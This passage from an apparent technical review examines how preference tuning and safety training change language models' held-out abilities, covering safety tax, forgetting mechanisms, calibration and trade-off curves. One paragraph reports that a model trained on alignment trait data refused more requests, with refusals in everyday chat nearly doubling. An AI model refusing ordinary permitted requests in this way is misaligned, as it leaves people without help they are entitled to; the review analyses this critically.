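Small models' scores do not always fall. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) tests DPO on three families of 1.5-billion-parameter models, using randomly chosen preference pairs and five seeds. DPO raised GSM8K scores slightly in each family but lowered scores on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, by 0.8 to 1.1 points. All of these comparisons use finished models, so they don't show whether the maths scores fell steadily or suddenly.

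### Sudden changes in logic probes

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, varied β across DPO runs on three 7-billion-parameter models. Pollanen measured summary scores on sets of probe questions, including logic probes, rather than benchmark accuracy. In Mistral-7B, the logic score changed sign over a narrow range of β. The final result at a given β also depended on the path training took to reach it, and at one fixed β, different seeds ended in opposite states. Pollanen calls this a phase transition, in the practical sense of an abrupt change that is sensitive to history and chance, and claims no underlying mechanism.

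LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B did not behave this way on the logic probes, though their scores on other probes did move. Yuan also cites a correlation of −0.91, from the same work, between the preference margin and logic performance in LLaMA. That would fit a smoother decline in logic performance as the margin grows across runs. But these runs used different values of β, which also sets how strongly DPO holds the model near the reference model. The correlation therefore compares different training setups and can't show how a model's logic performance changes as its training continues.

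### Safety training on reasoning models

Some of the steepest losses in reasoning come from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned each model with five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful questions and safe answers. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with no reward model or preference pairs, so their results are a comparison for RLHF rather than evidence about it.

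They tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought precedes a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning. The main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B. The table gives accuracy on three hard tests of maths and science, and the share of answers to harmful questions that an automatic judge rated harmful, all in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
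|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

The safer model reasons worse, and DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. But two training sets are too few to show the shape of the trade-off, and the sets differ in content as well as in strength. Another model, LIMO-32B, doesn't fit a simple trade-off between reasoning and safety. SafeChain lowered its GPQA score from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it safer, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only one point on GPQA with SafeChain, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest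 that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled what it would have written itself.

The team behind SafeChain reported that training on it improved reasoning on some benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks for s1.1-32B. Evidence on the length of reasoning in the training examples is also mixed. The short thoughts in DirectRefusal were associated with the larger loss, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a later study in which shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

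*SAVeR²* (2026) also defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning score from the model just before safety training, the equivalent of the reference model here. To avoid this drop, its method starts with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning about safety, then adds reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check.

### Chance and the shape of a curve

A curve from one run reflects both the effect of tuning and random variation between runs. In Li's five runs of plain DPO, GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. At that level of variation, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about three points, and a gap of six would not be very surprising. A fall of a few points on GSM8K in one run is therefore weak evidence that tuning caused it, but falls of 16 or 61 points are far too large to be this kind of noise.

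A steady fall in held-out scores has the best support. Lin and colleagues found it in translation and reading comprehension with best-of-n fine-tuning, and the three InstructGPT seeds show a milder fall with PPO, even with pretraining text mixed into training. In Yuan's eight runs, the average rate of wrong routing labels also rose at every checkpoint. The three studies used different training methods and different small models, but performance worsened in all of them. They don't establish how steep the fall would be in a much larger model, because none of them tracked one during training.

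The evidence for the early rise in commonsense accuracy comes from one 3B model. The sharp drop and partial recovery in routing accuracy was measured over eight seeds, but with only one model and one kind of data. The depth of the drop was fairly consistent, with accuracy between 44% and 65% at a margin of 3, but the recovery varied more, with one run ending at 49% and another at 77%.

Mistral's sudden change has the least support, because it appeared in only one of Pollanen's three models and differed from seed to seed. Averaging the results of more runs would not resolve this uncertainty. If half of the runs end with good logic scores and half with bad ones, the average is a middling score that no run produced, so the plot has to show each run separately.

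## When held-out scores stay level or rise

In several published comparisons, preference-tuned models scored as well as or better than the models they were tuned from on tests outside the reward. These comparisons use different baselines and tests from the InstructGPT study, so comparing their results with its losses is harder than it may seem.

### Anthropic's larger models

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results. The Anthropic team tuned models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons of answers, then averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, Lambada and ARC. The small models got much worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved with a zero-shot prompt and stayed level with a few-shot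 prompt. Bai and colleagues' answer to whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities was an "almost-categorical no".

The few-shot result is the better guide to ability, since a gain that appears only without examples probably comes mostly from recognising the request. Similarly, Bai and colleagues suspected that better instruction following explained why tuning on ordinary conversations improved the Python scores of models that already had extra training on code.

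Ouyang and colleagues singled out four tests on which InstructGPT regressed. Bai and colleagues used only one of them, HellaSwag, and left out translation, SQuADv2 and DROP. Five of their seven tests are multiple choice. TriviaQA, the only test on which their model did not improve, requires the model to recall a fact without any options to choose from. Bai and colleagues also tuned by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT, so their comparison with the base model covers all of the alignment training.

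### GPT-4's exam scores

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly claimed that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

The RLHF model did worse on 15 of the exams and better on 13, sometimes by a wide margin. AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. But most of the exams are short, so the microeconomics loss amounts to four questions out of 30 and the chemistry gain to eight out of 60. The plain average also gives a 25-question maths contest the same weight as a 1,080-question self-assessment for doctors, on which the RLHF model lost 3.2 points. If every question counts equally, using the question counts elsewhere in the report, the RLHF model's total was lower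 by fewer than ten questions out of about 3,300, so the two models were level by either method.

That is good evidence that GPT-4 kept its knowledge of exam subjects, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions, but much weaker evidence about everything else. OpenAI did not compare the two models on the written parts of the exams, because its method of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. For standard benchmarks, including DROP, HellaSwag and GSM8K, it published scores for the base model only. The report therefore has no before-and-after figures for the kind of reading test on which InstructGPT's scores fell.

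OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training method or data, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, kept its scores level. The tuning may have included a remedy for forgetting, such as the pretraining text that InstructGPT mixed in, or the reward may have covered exam-like questions.

### Replacing 5% of the training data

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, has a cleaner design. It compares two models trained from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received only OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. The other had 5% of that mix replaced with synthetic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one kind, for example, a good answer is to roll out a risky firmware update in stages.

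The reward for these conversations came from written criteria for each example rather than from a model of labellers' preferences, so the study tests alignment training more broadly, not RLHF in the narrow sense.

The trait data did what the team wanted. The model's average score on held-out conversations of the same kind rose from 0.406 to 0.607, and it beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit. Four tests measured ability and instruction following. Scores are in per cent, and the last column gives the difference in points with its 95% confidence interval:

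| Test | Baseline | With 5% trait data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of lost ability, but the apparent gains deserve more caution. The maths and instruction-following intervals include zero. More importantly, the team reports no repeated training runs, and its error bars cover only variation between test samples. In Li's DPO experiments, chance alone moved GSM8K scores by a few points between runs of the same recipe. Li's models were far smaller, but without a second run of each arm we can't say how much of a five-point gap comes from the trait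 data.

The baseline also limits what the comparison can show. It came from the same starting model as the trait-trained model, and both went through reinforcement learning on the standard mix. The paper doesn't list what is in that mix, but a company's standard mix presumably includes maths, science and coding. The study therefore measures the effect of replacing 5% of that training with alignment data, and can't show what the trait data would do on its own. It also doesn't give the starting model's scores on these four tests, so we don't know how far either model moved from it.

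The team trained a control model on the same conversations but with a reward for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten alignment and health tests, which suggests that the reward mattered more than the conversations. There are no GPQA or coding scores for this control, so the source of the gains in the table remains unexplained.

The trait-trained model did have one drawback outside the ability tests, a higher refusal rate. It refused 2.7% of everyday chat requests, against 1.5% for the baseline, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2%. In a test about users' emotional reliance on the model, refusals rose from 7% to 40%. Many of those requests are risky, and refusing them may be right. But refusals in everyday chat also nearly doubled, which none of the four scores above would have shown.

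### Reasoning models and factual recall

Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before answering can improve their factual recall, even though the training concentrates on other skills. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found this improvement in eight pairs of models, each a reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. They tested recall of facts about lesser-known people and things (PopQA), the meanings of patent codes, and the meanings of medical codes.

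When Zhang and colleagues asked for only the answer, the reasoning model scored higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The gap was widest on medical codes, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. The reasoning models tended to go through the classification from general to specific. To identify code 57.95, a model recalled the chapter, then the range 57.0–57.99, and then the procedure, replacement of a urinary catheter. The instruction-tuned models often guessed directly.

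Prompting both models to work through the hierarchy in this way closed much of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7%, while R1 barely changed, at 79.2%. With that prompt, the reasoning model was behind in six of the 24 comparisons, though the patent test has only 94 questions, so a difference of a point or two on it is not meaningful.

These results don't show that alignment training leaves recall intact. The baseline is an instruction-tuned model, not the base model, so if that earlier tuning lowered recall, the reasoning model may have recovered only part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the published models' recipes combine several stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

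In a controlled experiment, they took facts from PopQA that Qwen3-8B got wrong in three attempts, and searched a large text corpus to estimate how often each fact had appeared in pretraining. They trained the model on the facts that never appeared in the corpus, then tested it on common facts about other kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same data raised it to only 0.96%. A larger Qwen3 model went from 0% to 7.05% with reinforcement learning and to 0.64% with SFT.

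The model started at zero because the test set contains only questions it had failed. A model that answers with some randomness will get a few of these right on another attempt, even without training. The SFT result suggests this effect is small, so the gain from reinforcement learning looks real, though modest, since the model still missed about nine in ten of the facts.

### Does rewarding a task protect it?

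Scores may stay level because a task stops regressing once the reward covers it. Developers now train models on many problems with checkable answers, and it would be surprising if a model got worse at maths while being rewarded for correct answers. InstructGPT, by contrast, regressed on French translation, which had almost nothing to do with its reward.

Bai and colleagues' models improved at Python after tuning on conversations that had little to do with code, so a score can rise even when the task isn't rewarded. The improvement may come only from following instructions better, which doesn't require training to preserve the underlying skill.

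Drops in score are harder to dismiss when the training covered the task. Plain DPO on maths solutions severely lowered one model's GSM8K score, and Yuan's model got slightly worse at tool calls although its preference pairs included them. Both models trained on a fixed set of pairs, so they could do well in training by making the rejected answers less probable, without producing a correct answer themselves.

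An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to a narrower version of the explanation, that a skill holds up when the reward checks answers the model writes during training. They varied how recently the model had written its own training answers and kept the data fixed. Recall of the held-out facts was 3.4% when the answers all came from the model's initial state, 7.7% when they came from a fresh batch at each pass over the data, and 10.1% when the model wrote new answers before every update. Repeatedly fine-tuning on the current model's correct answers, a method similar to best-of-n fine-tuning, gave 9.6% recall, compared with 2.4% when the correct answers came from a single batch written by the initial model.

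This experiment shows how to improve a skill, which is not quite the same as stopping its decline. A direct test would tune one reference model twice with the same preference reward, once with checkable maths problems in the mix and once without, and compare GSM8K scores before and after. Jagadeesh and colleagues' study has the right structure, but it varied the alignment data and left the rest of the mix almost the same. The explanation is plausible, and I expect such a test would support it for skills with checkable answers, but none of these studies includes one.

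### What the reward leaves out

Even if rewarding a task protects performance on it, abilities that aren't rewarded can still decline. Calibration, for example, can get worse while accuracy holds. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU by comparing the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D with how often it was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse, even though exam scores on the same kind of multiple-choice question had stayed level. Software that uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check would do worse with the RLHF model.

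*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to what developers measure. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits doubt. The argument is sensible, but it relies on OpenAI's GPT-4 result for the effect of RLHF, so it isn't independent evidence of that effect. A reward may help with a related skill. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, the score for making assumptions and uncertainty visible to the user rose from 0.323 to 0.467. That score measures what the model writes about its uncertainty, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

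Predicting what people will actually do is another candidate. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its aligned version, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. The researchers gave a model the history up to a person's decision and read off the probabilities it gave to "accept" and "reject". They then measured how well these probabilities correlated with the real choices, and counted which model of each pair did better:

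| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They still won about five to one when both models in a pair received the same prompt, either as plain text or in the aligned model's chat format, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

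Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that alignment training favours behaviour people approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, while real players also bluff and retaliate. The results by round are consistent with this. In the first round of bargaining, before anyone had a grievance, the aligned models predicted better in 61 pairs and the base models in 32. From the second round on, the base models predicted better in 82 pairs and the aligned models in 4. In one-shot games, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, and so are the aligned models' predictions.

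They also argue that the aligned models' wins are evidence against forgetting, because a model that had forgotten things would do worse everywhere. This argument is weak, since a model can get worse at one task while improving at another. Lin and colleagues saw translation performance fall while commonsense accuracy rose.

The study also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, because most of the aligned models had gone through both. The researchers left out about half of the possible pairings in the repeated games, either because a model put too little probability on the allowed answers or because neither model predicted people's choices well. The base models still led under other cut-offs. But the result covers only open-weight models, and repeating the comparison on a closed model would require access to its base version.

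## Why scores fall: lost ability, suppressed ability or changed format

In comparisons by Shapira and colleagues, aligned models were worse than their base models at predicting what people do in bargaining games. Alignment training may have removed what the base models knew about bargaining, or the knowledge may still be in the weights but no longer affect the answers. On many benchmarks, a score can also fall because the scorer marks correct answers wrong. A developer can fix a scoring error directly and may recover a suppressed ability with a better prompt, but has to train a lost ability back in.

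### Telling the causes apart

| Test | What the researcher does | Result and likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised scoring | Ignore differences of form, such as "1" for "Item 1" | The score returns: changed format |
| Few-shot examples | Put solved examples before the question | The score returns: suppressed ability |
| Altered prompt | Reword the request or change its layout | The score returns: suppressed ability |
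| Brief retraining | Train for a few steps on examples of the old task | The score returns much faster than a new skill would develop: suppressed ability |

Researchers cannot test directly for a lost ability. They infer the loss when a score stays down through all four tests, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the prompts and scorers they tried.

Normalised scoring is the easiest test to run because it needs no new answers from the model. Yuan's scorer puts each reply in the first class that fits: wrong form, exact match, match after normalisation, or content error. Yuan used it to trace an apparent collapse in extraction to a change in how the model wrote section names. The scorer also accepted any routing reply that began with a valid label, so extra words after the label can't explain the 30-point loss on routing. However, a researcher who writes the normalisation rules after seeing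 the errors may excuse real mistakes.

Yuan also measured the probability that the model gave to each correct answer, which can reveal damage that accuracy hides. During training, the probability of each token in the correct answer fell on average to 86% of its earlier value on extraction, 35% on JSON and 23% on routing. JSON accuracy still fell only slightly, and Yuan suggests that the rigid format of a tool call keeps the output correct even when the probabilities have shifted a lot. On extraction, the probability of well-formed but wrong answers fell further than that of correct answers, to between 63% and 71% of its earlier value, so extraction was intact by this measure too.

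A few-shot prompt doesn't change the weights, so if it restores a score, the model may have kept the ability or learned the task from the examples. The earlier model therefore has to be given the same examples for comparison. The largest SFT model in the InstructGPT study passed this test on DROP, matching GPT-3 when given four solved passages. Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3, for example, recalled more medical codes when told to work down through the classification.

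Brief retraining changes the weights, and enough of it would teach the task to a model that had never known it, so the evidence that an ability survived is how quickly it recovers. Some remedies can't show that an ability survived because they may add it back. Averaging the tuned weights with the reference weights, for example, restores information from the reference model. *HyperRepair* (2026) recovers general abilities by adding a generated correction network to the fine-tuned weights, and that network may supply the abilities.

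All of these tests work better on single questions than on averages. *HyperRepair* cites evidence that aggregate scores can hide gains and losses on individual examples. Yuan's extraction results are a mild case, in which 22 new errors and 15 corrections across the eight runs produced a small drop in the average.

### How tuning for reward changes other scores

The reward has no term for translation or reading comprehension, so it neither encourages nor penalizes a drop in those scores. The scores still change because the model uses the same weights for every kind of answer. When PPO makes a well-liked email more probable, it changes weights that the model also uses to translate French.

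For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the change in the loss L on a held-out task is approximately

ΔL ≈ ∇L · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

The gradient ∇L gives how fast the held-out loss rises as each weight increases. Its product with Δθ, the gradient term, can be positive or negative. The curvature H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Near a model that already does the task well, the curvature term is usually positive whichever way the weights move, so it adds to the loss.

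A model with two weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose the preference loss has the gradient (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.1. The update goes against the gradient, so Δθ = (−0.1, −0.2). Suppose also that the held-out loss has a curvature of 4 for each weight, with no interaction between them. The curvature term is then ½ × 4 × (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.1 for any held-out task, and only the gradient term differs:

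| Held-out gradient | Relation to the preference gradient | Gradient term | Change in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | Conflicts | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| (2, −1) | At right angles | 0 | +0.1 |
| (2, 1) | Agrees | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The task whose gradient is at right angles to the preference gradient still gets slightly worse. With larger updates, the gradient term grows in proportion to the size of the update, but the curvature term grows with its square. An update four times as large changes the loss by +3.2 for the task that opposes the preference gradient, +1.6 for the task at right angles to it and 0 for the task that agrees with it. The task that agrees gains most when the update is twice the original size, and has lost the whole gain by four times. In the OpenLLaMA experiment by Lin and colleagues, commonsense accuracy also rose and then fell as reward increased, while translation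 fell from the start. One simple mechanism can produce both patterns, though nobody measured the gradients in that experiment.

When a model sits exactly at the optimum for some ability, the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses this case. The loss grows with the square of the part of the update that lies in the directions to which the ability is most sensitive. The paper derives this for fine-tuning that erodes earlier safety training, but the algebra is the same when preference tuning erodes a skill. Pretraining brings a model close to an optimum only for its training text as a whole, so the gradient for one task, such as French translation, can still be well away from zero.

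One remedy is to keep the update at right angles to the gradient of an ability, so that the gradient term in the formula is zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes gradients on small batches of general tasks, refreshes them every few steps, and removes the part of each safety update that lies along them. In the conflicting case above, this changes the update from (−0.1, −0.2) to (0.06, −0.12). The held-out loss rises by 0.036 instead of 0.5, but the preference loss falls by only 0.18 to first order instead of 0.5. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related projection in reinforcement learning for safety. Both methods protect only the abilities that the developers thought to include.

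### Young's definition of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turned the same geometry into a definition. Young works with activations, the numbers that the network computes at one layer while it processes text, instead of with weights. One direction in the space of activations, v, stands for safety. A movement along it makes the model's behaviour safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which its score rises fastest, and together these directions span a capability subspace. The tax rate is

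τ = ‖P v‖²

where v has length 1 and P v is the part of v that lies inside the capability subspace. If τ is 0, the safety direction is at right angles to every capability, and training can improve safety without affecting them. If τ is 1, it lies entirely inside the subspace, and every gain in safety must change some capability.

The theory also yields a trade-off curve. Training can shift the activations by at most a distance B, which Young derives from the KL penalty. It can therefore gain at most B√(1 − τ) in safety without changing any capability. In the two-weight example, the squared cosine of the angle between the preference gradient and the conflicting gradient is 0.64. If the formula carries over from activations to weights, with this value as τ, training can achieve 60% of the largest possible gain with no first-order loss of capability.

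Squaring discards the sign of the projection. The task that conflicts with the preference gradient and the task that agrees with it both have a τ of 0.64, although the first gets worse and the second improves. Young writes that when τ is 1, any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but this holds only if the two directions are opposite. When they coincide, Young's trade-off equation makes safety and capability rise together. The tax rate is better read as a measure of how much alignment must disturb a capability. Predicting whether the capability's score will fall also requires the sign of the projection.

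Young also predicts how the tax τ changes as models grow. Part of τ comes from real overlap between skills. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for instance, both depend on modelling what the reader believes. The rest arises because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features partly overlap. This incidental part is about m/d, where m is the number of unrelated capabilities and d is the number of dimensions. With 100 capabilities and 4,000 dimensions it would be 0.025. A developer could therefore plot the tax on each task against model size. If the tax shrinks towards zero, larger models will solve the problem, but a tax that levels off above zero reflects a real conflict.

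The theory depends on several assumptions:

- The network encodes safety and each capability as straight-line directions in its activations.
- Safety is one direction, or very few.
- The shift is small enough for a KL penalty to behave like a limit on distance.
- One average shift can stand for the different shifts that different inputs produce.
- For the prediction about size, unrelated features overlap more or less at random.

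Work on refusal, which seems to depend on a single direction in some models, gives some support to the first two. They are less convincing for a reward model trained on general helpfulness, which may favour length, tone, accuracy and caution at once.

Young ran no experiments and left the testing to future work. Young shows that several earlier results fit the theory, such as Niu and colleagues' finding that their method lowered scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by more on maths and coding. Young does not count these results as evidence, since many other theories would fit them equally well. Yuan writes that the uneven losses on the three company-filing tasks may be read as an instance of Young's idea, but that study did not measure any safety or capability directions. A proper test would measure the angles in a reference model and predict the loss on each benchmark before tuning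 the model.

### Suppressed first, lost later

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes an explanation for how fine-tuning suppresses a skill without erasing it. On this account, a language model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning skews that inference towards the tasks in the new data, so the model applies a different skill.

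Suppose a model initially treats translation and chat as equally likely, and a prompt favours translation by four to one. The model then translates 80% of the time. If tuning makes chat 19 times as likely as translation before the model reads the prompt, it translates only 17% of the time on the same prompt. Adding three solved examples to the prompt, each favouring translation by five to one, would raise that to 96%. A clearer prompt can therefore restore a score that had fallen a long way.

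*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a later study by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), examined how suppressed and lost abilities develop in training. It cites Kotha's team for the recovery under changed prompts, and Zheng and colleagues (2025) for a similar recovery after brief training on a few old examples. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other attributes came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes came from B's lists. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones, partly returned as it learned them, and later declined slowly. A's facts never reappeared in training, so the ones the model recalled again must have survived the collapse.

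The collapse came from a shift shared by all the old facts. Because the new answers had something in common, training moved the activations for every fact in the same direction, towards those answers. In a simplified version of the network, the speed of this shift was proportional to how much structure the facts shared, and without shared structure there was no collapse. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's output scores, the model recalled A's facts almost perfectly. Only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

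A repeat of the test on a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, used facts that the model already knew. Learning new facts about invented people caused the same collapse, partial recovery and decline in recall of the old facts. Learning about real products, where the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, lowered that recall permanently. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, and the study covers only one pretrained model and no preference tuning. If the mechanism carries over to RLHF, the product case is the closer parallel, because the qualities that reward models favour keep raising reward throughout training, so there would be no training pressure to undo the shift.

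Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that long training can turn a suppressed ability into a lost one. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which the model could write each symbol as any of six equivalent pairs, then continued training on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped writing the dropped pairs but still interpreted them correctly in the context, and replacing a retained pair with a dropped one barely changed the models' activations. This understanding faded only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

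Tripling the learning rate made the suppression about three times as fast and the deeper loss about nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues attribute the suppression to a steady push in one direction and the deeper loss to random variation between batches. This fits the formula for the held-out loss. Random movements have no preferred direction, so the gradient term averages out, but the curvature term grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate. When Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down the dropped pairs, the deeper loss still appeared at the expected time.

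They saw a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Until about step 100, it regained French immediately when French text was added back to training, but after that its ability to relearn dropped significantly. In two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, this gap between losing a skill and losing the ability to relearn it quickly appeared only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on narrowed data, not training on a reward.

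These results support Kotha's account of short fine-tuning but suggest it applies less fully to long runs. They may also help explain Yuan's routing curve, in which invented labels surged and then subsided while valid but wrong labels kept increasing. The surge resembles a temporary loss of access, and the steady increase resembles a lasting one, though Yuan did not run a test that could confirm this.

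### Losses that survive a better prompt

InstructGPT's few-shot results are the main evidence against suppression as a complete explanation. Fifteen solved French–English pairs in a prompt leave little doubt that the task is translation. If each pair favoured translation over chat by five to one, together they would outweigh almost any prior towards chat. Yet with those examples in the prompt, the plain PPO model's BLEU score was still a third lower than GPT-3's, and with four solved passages its SQuADv2 score was a quarter lower.

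Misjudging the task therefore can't explain most of these losses, but a change in format still might. BLEU penalises a translation that is accurate but freer than the human reference, and tuning for preferences could well encourage freer wording. Bilingual raters could determine whether the translations are worse or only freer. Wordy answers can't explain the smaller loss on HellaSwag, because the model writes nothing on that benchmark.

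The recovery with PPO-ptx doesn't settle the question either, because the added pretraining text could have prevented the loss of a skill or retaught it. Briefly retraining the finished PPO model on reading comprehension would have been more informative, but the paper reports no such test.

Changing the prompts also failed to bring back the skill that Shapira and colleagues measured. They tried 14 versions of the prompt in the bargaining and negotiation games, ten of which gave usable results. In some, the model had to predict what a human would do, and in others it played a role, such as a selfish or an emotional player. The base and aligned models in each pair received the same wording, and the base model predicted people's choices better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The instruction to predict a human's choice didn't close the gap, as the base models won 105 of those comparisons and the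 aligned models won 3. These results rule out many simple explanations based on wording. But the prompts included no solved examples of people's choices, and the models weren't retrained, so the aligned models could still have the knowledge in a form that instructions don't reach.

Some loss may be unavoidable even with good training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and find that the model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on it. Replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting but could not take it below that bound. Above the bound, the amount of forgetting depended on how they optimised the model. Their experiments concern fine-tuning in general, so they don't show how close preference tuning comes to the bound.

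## The trade-off curve and limits on distance from the reference model

If a model loses some ability during preference tuning, its developer has to decide how much loss to accept for a given gain in reward. The simplest remedies limit how far tuning can move the model from its reference model. They tend to reduce both the loss and the gain, so a better held-out score alone doesn't show that a remedy works.

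### The Pareto front

Suppose a team has four tuned versions of the same reference model, with these invented scores:

| Model | Reward | French–English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 34 |
| B | 2.0 | 32 |
| C | 1.8 | 30 |
| D | 3.0 | 26 |

Model B beats C on both measures, so nobody has a reason to use C. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other available model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Which of the three is best depends on how much the developer values translation. The front also depends on which models exist. A new model with a reward of 3.1 and a BLEU score of 27 would remove D from it.

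A developer can trace a method's trade-off curve by training the same reference model several times and changing one setting, such as the strength β of the KL penalty. For example, the developer could train with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, plot each model's reward against its held-out score, and draw a line through the three points. Comparing two methods by one model each is weak evidence, because the model with the better held-out score may only have been tuned less. It is more useful to compare held-out scores at equal reward. The two curves may cross, in which case one method is better for light tuning and the other for heavy tuning.

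### Comparing two curves fairly

The rewards have to come from a single reward model, because the units of reward have no meaning outside it.

A front keeps only the best models, so it favors lucky runs. With the 2.3-point standard deviation that Li found between DPO runs on GSM8K, the best of three runs will on average be about two points above a typical run, and the best of ten about three and a half. A method with more runs therefore gets a better front by luck alone. Averaging several seeds at each setting reduces this advantage. Lin and colleagues ran PPO with three seeds and kept the best models, which slightly favors PPO in any comparison with a method that had one run.

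In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning by training dozens of models under different settings, keeping those within two accuracy points of the front and fitting a curve for each method. Their settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only ten for reinforcement learning. That imbalance favours SFT, which still came out worse, so it doesn't undermine their result. But they filtered the models on the same scores they plotted, so both curves are probably a little optimistic.

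A developer should choose settings on one group of tests and report results on another. The InstructGPT paper uses SQuADv2 and DROP for both.

Averaging across tests can also flatten a trade-off curve. For example, a four-point loss in translation and a four-point gain on commonsense questions average to no change. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) averages the drop over every test outside the training task, including competition maths and two safety datasets. This average summarises the overall damage fairly but can't show which ability suffered.

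### The best model under a KL penalty

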